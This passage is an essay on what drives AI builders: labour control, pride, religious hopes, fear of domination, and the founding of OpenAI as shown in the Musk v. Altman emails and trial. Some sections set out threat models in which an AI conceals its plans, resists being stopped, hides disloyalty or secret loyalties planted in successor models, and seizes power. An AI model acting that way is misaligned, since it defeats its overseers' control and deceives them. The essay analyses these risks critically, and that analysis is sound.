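*Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master* (2024) objects that Pasquinelli's book does not concretely explain how relations between employers and workers drove the design of AI. Pasquinelli faults earlier studies for viewing AI "from above" and overlooking workers' knowledge, but Kohlbry argues that he somewhat undercuts this criticism by acknowledging that AI takes its form from artificial neural networks. Gary Hall's *30-Second Book Review No.3* complains that Pasquinelli settles the politics of AI in advance by starting from a nineteenth-century theory of labour.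 In *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies* (2024), Pasquinelli replies that Kohlbry has the book's political aims backwards.

Kohlbry's point about causes seems to be the one that matters. Computing and the division of labour clearly resemble each other, and Babbage did connect them, but the resemblance doesn't explain why Rosenblatt built what he did. Even if computing did descend from the division of labour, that would tell us little about people's motives today, just as the US military's funding of the internet's predecessor tells us little about why people use the internet now.

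### The pleasure of being obeyed

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a more private kind of control in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, an early chatbot, and was disturbed by how seriously people took it. He had watched young men sit at computer consoles for twenty or thirty hours at a time, eat whatever others brought them, and sleep on cots near the machine. He called them compulsive programmers and said that, unlike ordinary professionals, they used the problem they were working on as an excuse to be at the computer.

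Weizenbaum thought that programming attracted people because it gave them power. A programmer invents a small world and writes its laws, and no emperor has ever had such obedient subjects. Yet the compulsive programmer's control is partly an illusion, because he keeps patching his program until he no longer understands it. Weizenbaum compared him to a gambler who explains away each loss and is sure his next trick will work.

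Weizenbaum's portrait is one man's impression of the people around him, and he was already a critic of his field, so we can't infer from it how common such people were. It also fits modern AI less well than the programs of the 1970s. Nobody writes out the rules that a large language model follows. Developers train the model and then have to find out what it does, so they get less of the pleasure of commanding and more of the pleasure of gambling. And a person who enjoys being obeyed by a machine needs only a machine of his own. He has little reason to mind if someone else builds AGI first, so the portrait doesn't explain why AI companies hurry, though it may explain why some of their employees love the work.

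### The servant its owner cannot master

People imagined machines that obey long before there were computers. In Book I of the *Politics*, Aristotle imagines tools that do their own work, either on command or by anticipating what is needed. If shuttles could weave like this, he writes, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. He was explaining why households had slaves, but the passage also describes a way to control work without controlling people.

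Aristotle's sentence describes two kinds of tool. A shuttle that moves on command needs no understanding, but one that sees what is needed has to judge what its owner wants, and it could judge wrongly or want something else.

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their identity. They hope for a life free of work and fear becoming redundant. They hope AI will satisfy their desires and fear they will no longer need one another. They also hope AI will give them power over others and fear it will turn against them. Cave and Dihal call this last pair dominance and uprising, and argue that control links the hope to the fear in every pair.

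The survey covers what people imagine, which may be quite unlike what builders want or what AI will do. But there is a good reason to link dominance with uprising. Suppose a ruler wants an AI that can defeat rivals who have clever advisers and armies of their own. The AI must foresee moves that the advisers miss, conceal its plans from them and keep working when they try to stop it. These are the same abilities it would need to defeat the ruler. The ruler also can't check a plan he can't follow, so he has to trust the AI when it says it serves him. An AI capable enough to make him dominant may therefore be too capable for him to control.

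This is less of a contradiction than it sounds. Elephants obey people they could easily kill, and an AI might likewise be both far more capable than its owner and perfectly obedient. But the owner would have difficulty knowing that it was obedient. He could use a weaker AI that he understands, but it would give him less power over his rivals. He could keep a staff of experts to inspect the AI, but then he would depend on the experts. Several AI systems could check one another, as long as they did not all share the same fault. Each of these precautions takes away some of the mastery the owner wanted. An owner who wants AI only for weaving or medicine can accept them much more easily.

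*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how small groups might use AI to seize power, describes a version of this danger. If plotters used an AI that only pretended to share their goals, their coup might succeed, but the AI could then seize power for itself. Plotters would presumably avoid an obviously disloyal AI, so the danger comes from one that hides its disloyalty well.

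Owners can also lose control without any uprising. Cave says in Cambridge Alumni Magazine's *Always on my mind* that every technical advance brings both power and dependence. Google Maps lets people find their way anywhere, but they have forgotten how to navigate by the moss on trees. If a ruler let AI run his army for twenty years, people might no longer remember how to run it themselves.

### Ruling without willing helpers

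The most worrying possibility is that control over work becomes control over people. Forethought observes that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. Coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI could do all these people's jobs, a ruler would need far fewer willing people, and strikes and mutinies would lose most of their power.

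Forethought describes three ways this could happen. First, leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves. In one scenario, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. Second, the head of an AI company could order his systems to build a secret loyalty to him into their successors, which would pass it on to later systems until the army bought one. Third, a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to hack weapons, design new ones or plan a more conventional coup. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

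All three depend on AI much more capable than any that existed when Forethought published the study in April 2025. The first two also require governments or armies to give it important jobs, and armies have strong reasons to be careful about who can command their weapons. Forethought predicts that military competition will overcome much of this caution, but a government that saw the danger could buy its systems from several suppliers and make sure no one person commanded enough of them to stage a coup.

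All this shows that AI could give someone the opportunity to seize power, but not that anyone is building AI for that purpose. Forethought itself says that leaders have ordinary reasons to want loyal AI, whatever they intend to do later. A chief executive wants staff who follow instructions, and a president wants officials who carry out the policies that voters chose. Either could demand obedient AI in good faith and only later discover how much power it gave them.

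But the opportunity to seize power may also create the motive. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only once they saw a clear chance of success. If so, looking for people who already plan to rule would miss most of the danger, and the sincere good intentions of today's AI builders would offer only limited reassurance.

How builders respond to Forethought's proposed safeguards would be a better guide to what they want. Companies could adopt security rules that bind even their senior executives, let outsiders inspect models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. A builder who wants cures or scientific discoveries would lose little by agreeing, whereas one who wants power over other people would have to give up that aim. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because sharing a dangerous model makes it easier to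 steal, and an honest builder might refuse for that reason alone.

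## Pride, glory and the making of a mind

A builder could accept all of Forethought's safeguards, give up any chance of ruling others, and still hate to come second. We usually call this pride, but people use the word for at least four different things, which lead to quite different behaviour.

### Four kinds of pride

Satisfaction in good work is the most innocent kind of pride. A joiner feels it when sanding the back of a drawer, where nobody will look. An AI developer who feels it should be willing to delay a release to fix a fault, and not much mind if a rival finishes first with something well made.

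Wanting to be first means wanting to beat particular people. Hobbes claims in the eleventh chapter of *Leviathan* that people who compete for praise give the dead more credit than they deserve, because they "contend with the living, not with the dead" and want to diminish the glory of living rivals. An AI builder with this motive is likely to praise Alan Turing more readily than a competing laboratory.

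People who want to be recognised as superior need an audience as well as a rival. In *Emile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguishes ordinary self-love, which is satisfied once a person has what he needs, from *amour-propre*, which depends on comparison with others. He claims that *amour-propre* can never be satisfied, because it requires other people to prefer us to themselves, and they won't. The substitution test relies on the assumption that a proud builder might accept a rival's victory if he were given credit. If Rousseau is right, credit would satisfy him only until another rival appeared.

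The wish to create as a god creates has more to do with refusing a superior than with beating rivals. Augustine, in *The City of God*, defines pride as a "craving for undue exaltation", which occurs when the soul leaves God and "becomes a kind of end to itself". By this definition, a person is proud if he refuses to have anyone above him, and making something impressive is not enough to make him so. Hobbes opens *Leviathan* by saying, without alarm, that human art imitates God's and can make "an artificial animal". A builder with Augustine's kind of pride should resent an auditor more than a competitor, because the auditor has authority over him. He would insist on deciding what the new mind is like, but unlike someone who wants control, he might happily let it go free afterwards.

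### The shame of having been born

Proud makers feel bigger because of what they make, but Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, thought that machines were making people feel smaller. His book *The Obsolescence of the Human*, published in German in 1956 and in English in 2025, describes his visit to a technology exhibition in California in 1942 with a friend he calls T. When the machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as though they were too clumsy to be seen beside the machines. Anders called this embarrassment at having been born rather than made "Promethean shame", after the Titan who gave people fire. Engineers can redesign a machine and replace its parts, but people have to make do with the bodies they were born with.

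Anders explains why people may not be proud of machines that people made. In a passage quoted by the website Desperado Philosophy, he says that most of us encounter products as things to buy, which are more likely to be "proof of one's own insufficiency than evidence of one's power". This explanation fits T. but not an engineer, so AI developers should be among the last people to feel Promethean shame. But they train their models rather than write them, so they may be closer to T. than the engineers of 1942 were. Developers who did feel this shame would probably defer to the machine's judgement and want to become more like it, and they would have no particular reason to mind who built it first.

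Anders's idea of a "Promethean gap" may fit AI companies better. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, explains it as the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. Anders's main example was the hydrogen bomb. An executive who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% and then carries on with routine work seems to show the same gap. Dawsey objects that Anders blames machines for what capitalism does, and that he treats the failure of imagination as shared by everyone, although workers and owners have opposed interests. The objection seems fair for AI, where very few people decide what to build.

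Hannah Arendt, Anders's former wife, thought people wanted to escape the human condition. She begins *The Human Condition* (1958) with the launch of the first artificial satellite the year before. She writes that the immediate reaction was relief at a first step towards escape from the earth, not pride in human power. She saw the same wish in attempts to create life in a test tube. The future man whom scientists promise, she writes, seems to rebel against existence as "a free gift from nowhere" and to want to exchange it for something he has made himself.

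Someone with the wish Arendt describes should value an artificial mind because it is artificial, even if it is no better than the mind of a person he could hire. A company would find it difficult to raise billions of dollars on that basis. Her remark fits people who hope to leave their own biology behind better than it fits a company that sells help with programming.

### Religious hopes

Such people exist in AI, and two scholars have studied what they wrote. David Noble, the historian of machine tools, argues in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that a Christian hope of recovering humanity's original, godlike perfection has driven Western technology for about a thousand years. He insisted that he meant this link with religion literally. His evidence is mostly the writings of notable people, from medieval monks and Francis Bacon to the makers of atomic weapons and spacecraft. The Frailest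 Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* summarises his chapter on AI, which covers Turing, Claude Shannon, Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others. Noble found that the hope of a disembodied intelligence, as a step towards personal immortality, had often inspired their field. He also quotes a researcher who simulated living things on computers and said, "I am God to the universes I create".

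In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a professor of religious studies, examines a narrower set of texts, chiefly popular books by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. Although writers of this kind almost all reject God, Moravec and Kurzweil have similar beliefs. They despair of brains that forget and die, expect a new world of thinking machines, and hope to copy human minds into it. They also consider the change morally good, which brings them close to the view that AI may rightly inherit the future.

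In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci investigated how far these hopes had spread. Of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed, 30% had read at least one of the books. But when he visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people said they had never discussed the claims before. He concludes that robotics research in the West for the most part "does not and cannot depend upon" such promises.

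The obvious objection to both scholars is that people can use the same language without having the same motive. Michael Barnes, reviewing Noble's book for Metanexus, suspects that people wanted the technology anyway and justified it in whatever terms their culture respected. He points out that horse collars and better windmills came before the prophecies that Noble treats as their inspiration. He also complains that readers can't tell from the book what proportion of engineers held these beliefs. Gerrie (2005), in *Techno-Eschatology*, adds that Noble samples the enthusiasts and neglects Christians who distrusted technology, including Augustine. Geraci says that the AI authors use themes of salvation to give their books "cultural authority", which suggests that some of the likeness to religion is salesmanship.

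Geraci reports that Shinto priests performed rituals when some Japanese factories introduced robots, and he takes this as evidence that religion affects how a country develops and receives technology. But Japan and the United States both built industrial robots, so their difference in religion seems to have affected how people welcomed the robots more than whether they wanted them.

How people act would be better evidence than the language they use. In Religion Dispatches' *The Cult of Kurzweil*, Geraci mentions practices meant to keep believers alive until they can upload their minds. Someone who reorganises his daily life around a prophecy probably believes it. But not wanting to die isn't pride in any of the four senses. Someone who hopes AI will make him immortal needn't care who builds it, though he will care very much when it is built. This could explain why an ageing believer would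 hurry even if he had no rivals.

### When someone else gets the credit

Pride parts company with curiosity and benevolence when a person can have the discovery, or the benefit, without the credit.

Isaac Newton worked out calculus in the 1660s and published very little about it for decades, so he evidently did not need an audience. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published his own version in 1684. In the quarrel that followed, a Royal Society committee ruled in Newton's favor in 1712, in a report he had largely written himself. By then he had known the mathematics for more than forty years, so curiosity can't explain why he went to so much trouble.

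The sociologist Robert Merton thought such quarrels were too common to blame on a few vain men. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), he argues that science rewards people mainly with recognition, so a scientist who demands credit may be defending a rule as well as himself. Charles Darwin seems to have cared about both credit and fair conduct. When Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay on natural selection in 1858, Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell that all his originality would be "smashed". A week later he told Lyell he would rather burn his whole book than have anyone think he had behaved in "a paltry spirit".

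AI has its own long dispute about credit. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented an influential kind of neural network in the 1990s, objected when Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, and again when Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He thinks they neglected the work of others, including Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained deep networks in Soviet Ukraine in the 1960s and died in 2007. Schmidhuber may well be right about the history, whatever his motive.

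Some people turn recognition down. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem in geometry, online in 2002 and 2003. He declined the Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar prize in 2010, saying that Richard Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. Nobody who wanted to be recognized as superior would do this. Perelman shows that curiosity and satisfaction in good work can be enough motivation, although his case is so unusual that mathematicians still talk about it.

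An inventor who gives away an invention may still want the credit for it. When a television interviewer asked Jonas Salk in 1955 who owned the patent on his polio vaccine, he replied, "Could you patent the sun?" David Oshinsky reports in *Polio* (2005) that lawyers had already advised that a patent application would probably fail, so Salk may have had little money to give up. Oshinsky also reports that Salk did not thank the colleagues in his own laboratory in his speech that day, and that some of them never forgave him.

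Pride can even lead scientists to publish. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, because he feared a German bomb. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway. Richard Rhodes writes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that Joliot called the proposal reasonable but too late, since news of similar work was already out. That may have been true, but a member of his team had taken an earlier paper to the airport himself so that it would reach London sooner.

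In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which the company could have kept secret. Publication made them famous and helped Google's competitors. Researchers motivated by benevolence, curiosity or a desire for recognition would all have published it. A company determined to be first would have kept it secret, so secrecy is some evidence of a wish to win, though a laboratory worried about misuse would also be secretive. Publicly crediting a living rival is better evidence of a builder's modesty than releasing a model.

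### Playing God

People who accuse AI builders of playing God sometimes mean only that the builders are arrogant, but the accusation can also be a religious argument.

1. Only God has the right to create minds.
2. People who build advanced AI are trying to create a mind.
3. They are therefore claiming a right that belongs to God.

Parents create minds too. A believer can answer that parents do not design their children, but a secular reader still has no reason to accept the first premise. Arendt's phrase suggests an argument from gratitude instead of God, in which the wrong is exchanging a life we were given for one we make. This argument is not much better, because a gift from nowhere has no giver to offend, and spectacles and vaccines also replace something given with something made.

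A third version is about authority, and I think it survives.

1. Nobody may impose a huge and possibly irreversible change on everyone without giving them a say.
2. Superintelligence would be such a change.
3. The people building it are a small group whom the rest of humanity never appointed, and they cannot reliably predict what it will do.
4. They therefore may not go ahead on their own authority.

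Arendt supports something like this. She calls the use of our new powers "a political question of the first order", which professional scientists and professional politicians can hardly settle for everyone else. The argument's weak point is its first premise, because the inventors of printing and the contraceptive pill did not ask everyone's permission, and we are better off for it. A defender has to rely on the word "irreversible", so the argument is strong against superintelligence but weak against a system its makers can still switch off.

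The objection that AI builders lack a public mandate is not about pride, because it applies even to a humble builder. A fair public vote would answer it completely, even if the builder were insufferable, but would not answer Augustine's objection to pride itself.

### Ambition in good science

Augustine admits that the love of glory can be useful. In the fifth book of *City of God* he says that Romans who wanted honour and praise served their country well and suppressed their greed. He adds in the next chapter that it is better still to resist the love of praise, or at least to love what is right more than praise.

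The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a more precise defence in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), arguing that scientists who want credit may divide themselves among methods better than scientists who want only the truth. Suppose ten researchers are competing for one prize. The better method has a 60% chance of success and the worse one 30%, independently of each other and of how many people use them. If all ten choose the better method, each has a 6% chance of the prize. A researcher who switches to the worse method has a 12% chance of being the only one to succeed (0.4 × 0.3), so an ambitious researcher will switch. The chance that somebody solves the problem then rises from 60% to 72%.

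This is a good defence of ambition in most of science, where rivals check each other's results and can correct a hurried mistake later. It is weaker when the mistake might be a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. A prize for finishing first also rewards people who skip the checks. Ambition would do less harm if researchers could win fame by finding faults in a model before its release. The search for faults might then benefit from the same spread of methods.

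So pride is not always a fault in an AI builder. Satisfaction in good work is close to a virtue, since it makes people unwilling to release something shoddy. The wish to be first is more dangerous, mainly because the companies still decide for themselves when their models are safe enough to release, and a company that wants to be first may judge its own model too leniently.

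## The fear of being dominated, and the founding of OpenAI

A company may also want to be first because it fears whoever would otherwise win. Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official who wrote *The Prince* around 1513, thought this kind of fear was quite different from ambition. In chapter 9 he says that in every city the great want to command and oppress the people, who want to be free of both. He repeats the distinction in his *Discourses on Livy*, where he argues that conflict between the two groups produced Rome's laws in favour of liberty (I.4), and that a republic should make the people the guardians of its liberty because they have less hope of seizing power for themselves (I.5).

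Machiavelli also saw that one disposition can turn into the other. At the end of I.5, he says that people who fear losing what they have behave much like people who want more, because they feel safe in their possessions only if they add to them.

Hobbes turned this into an argument for anticipation, or mastering others before they become a danger. Suppose Anna fears Boris.

1. Boris may soon be strong enough to dominate Anna.
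2. She cannot count on his goodwill, and nobody else is able to restrain him.
3. Nothing short of overpowering him would protect her.
4. She can become strong enough to do so before he is ready.
5. She should therefore try to overpower him first.

Hobbes's own remedy was a government strong enough to restrain both of them, and under such a government Anna would have no need to act. She may also have less drastic ways to protect herself, just as someone who fears burglars can buy a lock instead of robbing them first. And her attempt may backfire, because Boris is likely to notice her preparations and speed up his own.

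Even when the argument works, it protects only Anna, because everyone else is now subject to her instead of Boris. That is enough if she cares only about her own safety, but not if she set out to save everybody from domination. In that case she would also have to limit her own power before she won, because afterwards nobody could make her.

### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

The founding of OpenAI is the best-documented case of this fear among AI builders, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made many private emails public. Musk traces the company to an argument with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), he testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humans. Page supposedly replied that that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk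 a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI.

Page does not seem to have given his own account in public. The best corroboration comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party and described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). In Tegmark's account, Page also accuses Musk of being speciesist and defends digital life as a natural and desirable next step in evolution. Tegmark wrote this years before the lawsuit, so Page probably did use the word "speciesist". But Tegmark was not a neutral witness, because his institute had accepted $10 million from Musk. He also presents Page as having an unusual philosophy about who should inherit the future, and the claim that Page would not mind everyone dying seems to rest on Musk alone.

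It is also odd that this argument with Page led Musk to fear a dictator. Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* quotes a 2025 deposition in which he said that this conversation and others made him fear "a unipolar world where any one person would control AI". He had in mind Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, not Page. Musk says Page was happy for machines to replace people, but someone with that view need not want any person to rule.

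### Someone other than Google

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk on 25 May 2015. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the released messages.

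Taken literally, Altman's words mean he would have been content with almost any winner except Google, which suggests fear more than a wish for control. But he also had good reason to mention Google, because he was asking a very rich man already known for warning about AI to support a project that Altman would help lead.

In June Altman proposed that five people should govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation would use its technology "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In the same email Altman discussed an open letter calling for AI regulation, and suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory had got going. Regulation was the closest available thing to the government Hobbes prescribed, so Altman was proposing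 to start building AI before asking for that government. Musk testified that he had also gone to the government, meeting President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports.

Musk wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind". In an email in Field (2026), *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he said the name conveyed the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In his draft of the December founding announcement, he wrote that OpenAI would spread AI as broadly as possible, so that its power would not be "overly concentrated".

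This idea changed within a month. In January 2016 someone whose name the court record omits warned Musk that giving away AI technology might be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, answered that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup". Sutskever's worry was reasonable, since an unscrupulous person with enough computers might misuse what OpenAI published. But sharing the benefits of a technology doesn't spread power over it, and the people who benefit could still have to obey whoever controls it.

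On 22 February 2016 Musk wrote to Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that if it won, that would be really bad news "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". The email was private, so he probably meant it. But Brockman had only asked him how much to pay new staff, and Musk's other reason for paying more was that OpenAI would otherwise "get whipped by Deepmind". He seems to have both feared DeepMind's rule and been unwilling to lose to it, and the email doesn't show which mattered more.

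### What Hassabis wanted

Musk gave no source for DeepMind's supposed philosophy, which is also ambiguous, since one mind ruling the world could mean a single very powerful AI or Hassabis himself. According to Axios's account of their rivalry, Hassabis was more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries, which fits his public statements at the time. Public statements are weak evidence, but he also sold his company to a much larger one in 2014, which would have been unwise if he wanted to rule the world.

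Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2021 that DeepMind's founders spent years after the sale asking Google for more independence and failed to get it. According to her sources, they considered a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Musk and Altman said something very similar when they founded OpenAI. DeepMind's founders may have mainly wanted Google to stop controlling them, so the episode does not prove that Hassabis would have been safe to trust with AGI, but it does make him a poor example of someone who believed in rule by one mind.

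DeepMind behaved like a competitor. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits to "try to kill it". OpenAI raised its salaries in response. Companies often bid for each other's staff, but someone who already fears a dictator will easily see those bids as an attack.

### The fight over Musk's majority

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, more than they could raise from donors. They began to discuss a for-profit company and had to settle who would own and control it.

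In August, Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, summarised a meeting with Brockman and Sutskever. According to Field's description of her summary, the two men would let Musk control the company for its first two or three years but would not negotiate about what came after. They wanted "an ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company.

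This exchange is better evidence about Musk's motives than anything he wrote about DeepMind. Someone who wanted only to escape domination should have welcomed the agreement, since it would have protected Musk from his co-founders as much as it protected them from him, while someone who wanted control would have found it annoying. There are more innocent explanations for his reaction, since Musk was paying for most of the project and may have been tired of haggling. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reports that he said he needed full control because he had been "burned by not having it in the past". If that report is accurate, Musk took the same step as Anna, from defending himself to overpowering others.

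The founders disagreed less about shares. A proposal that Musk's adviser attributed to Brockman and Sutskever gave Musk 51.2% and the other three founders 11.01% each. The main dispute was therefore whether and when Musk's control would end.

On 13 September Musk set out his terms in an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He could appoint four directors, and his co-founders would hold three seats. He hoped the board would grow to 12 people, or to 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose.

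A new director could join the board only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's appointees could have kept the board at seven and preserved his majority. Musk testified in 2026 that his majority would have been diluted as OpenAI took on more shareholders, as had happened at Tesla, where he now owns about 15%. OpenAI replied that he gave no assurance of this (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). OpenAI seems to be right, at least about the terms in this email. Tesla is also an awkward comparison for Musk, because he still runs it.

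A week later Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. He had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk was worried that Hassabis could create one, and so were they. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

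Brockman and Sutskever used the phrase "AGI dictatorship" to describe what Musk feared, though press reports sometimes credit the phrase to Musk. Their argument does not depend on Musk having bad intentions, because unchecked power is enough for domination. They were asking Musk to meet the standard he applied to Hassabis.

They also said they could not fully trust Altman's judgement, did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and wondered how AGI was connected to his political goals. They admitted that they had kept quiet about control partly because they expected their shares to make them money. People do not usually admit this to the other side of a negotiation unless it is true. Altman does not seem to have taken the letter well. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a message Zilis sent two days later, saying he had admitted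 to losing a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever.

Musk replied within minutes that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

The quarrel continued for months. In November Brockman wrote of Musk in his private journal that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it into a company without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and that unless they acted dramatically "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". He proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which would have solved the shortage of money and given him the control he had failed to get in September. They refused, and he left the board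 in February.

Brockman replied to that January email that it would not matter who won if everyone died, so OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook and refuse to destroy the world in a close race. The slogan comes from Cold War pacifists, who preferred communist rule to nuclear war. On this view, even Hassabis's dictatorship would be better than extinction, and there must be some level of risk at which OpenAI should let him win, though Brockman did not say what level. He also listed this outlook among the ways to keep the "moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, so he was thinking about its reputation as well.

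### What the trial tested

Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. The case that reached a federal jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026 was about whether the defendants had betrayed a charity by moving its work into a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was not a trial on the safety risks of AI. The witnesses kept returning to who wanted to be a dictator, although the case was not formally about that either.

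Musk testified that he could have founded OpenAI as a for-profit company but chose not to, for the public good. Brockman testified that Musk himself sought unilateral control. In ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), Brockman recalls that Musk at first seemed open to Altman being chief executive but finally said that "people needed to know he was in charge". Altman told the court that Musk wanted his control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour as an expert, said that the "winner take all" struggle for AGI was itself a threat to humanity.

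Each founder's testimony helped his own side, so it deserves much less weight than the emails. Brockman's recollection is the most credible because he made the same point in his 2017 letter, years before the lawsuit. Altman's claim about the children is weaker. It also appears in OpenAI's account of the negotiations, but Musk's opponents wrote that account too.

Both sides quoted the emails selectively, and their summaries, though not fabricated, are more damning than the documents themselves. Musk's lawyers wrote that he insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic" endeavour. In the fuller notes that OpenAI published, he is asking how to turn the nonprofit into something essentially philanthropic that is also a corporation. OpenAI says that Musk demanded "absolute control", but in his email of 13 September he asked for initial control and predicted that it would soon shrink.

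On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, and the judge accepted its verdict the same day. The deadlines for his three claims had passed between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and their verdict is not evidence of anyone's motives. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports. The appeal that xAI was pursuing in July is in a separate case about trade secrets.

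### Why the founders ended up fighting each other

OpenAI's founders set out to prevent one person from controlling AGI, but within two years they were fighting over which of them would control it. Hypocrisy is the simplest explanation, since Musk went from opposing one man's control to asking for majority control himself. The judge also remarked on the irony that Musk was now building a company in the field he called so dangerous.

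But the same thing could happen to sincere people, since each founder could believe that control was safest with him. The fear also grew as the project improved, because who controlled the laboratory mattered only if it succeeded. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had not seriously considered the implications of success because it seemed "so hubristic". Musk demanded that they restructure soon after OpenAI's software beat the best human players at the video game Dota.

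Machiavelli would probably have objected to the guardians Altman and Musk proposed, because he wanted to entrust liberty to people with little hope of ruling. Altman's five governors were to be rich and powerful men from the technology industry. Musk's 12 or 16 directors were to have "strong & sensible morals" and be chosen by the existing directors. Mother Jones observes that these men feared one person's control but were not interested in delegating power to anyone else. Their designs would have spread power among the powerful and given the people none, although a board of 16 rivals would still have been safer than a single ruler.

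Musk's departure did not solve the problem, because it removed one of the founders' checks on Altman. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. The board had the formal power to remove him, but it could not keep him out because nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. In his lawsuit, Musk portrays Altman as the kind of ruler he had once feared Hassabis would become.

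Anthropic's founding looks broadly similar to OpenAI's. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after doubting Altman's commitment to safety, and started a competitor in 2021. The public record is much thinner, however, so it would be a guess to say that they feared Altman's rule rather than his carelessness. Amodei has said in interviews that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to carry out your own. That reason is consistent with either benevolence or ambition. Anthropic did take one precaution that OpenAI's founders could not agree on in 2017. It gave a trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, the power to elect a majority of its board. This limits the founders' power but gives the public none, because the trustees choose their own successors.

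### Are the powerful afraid of themselves?

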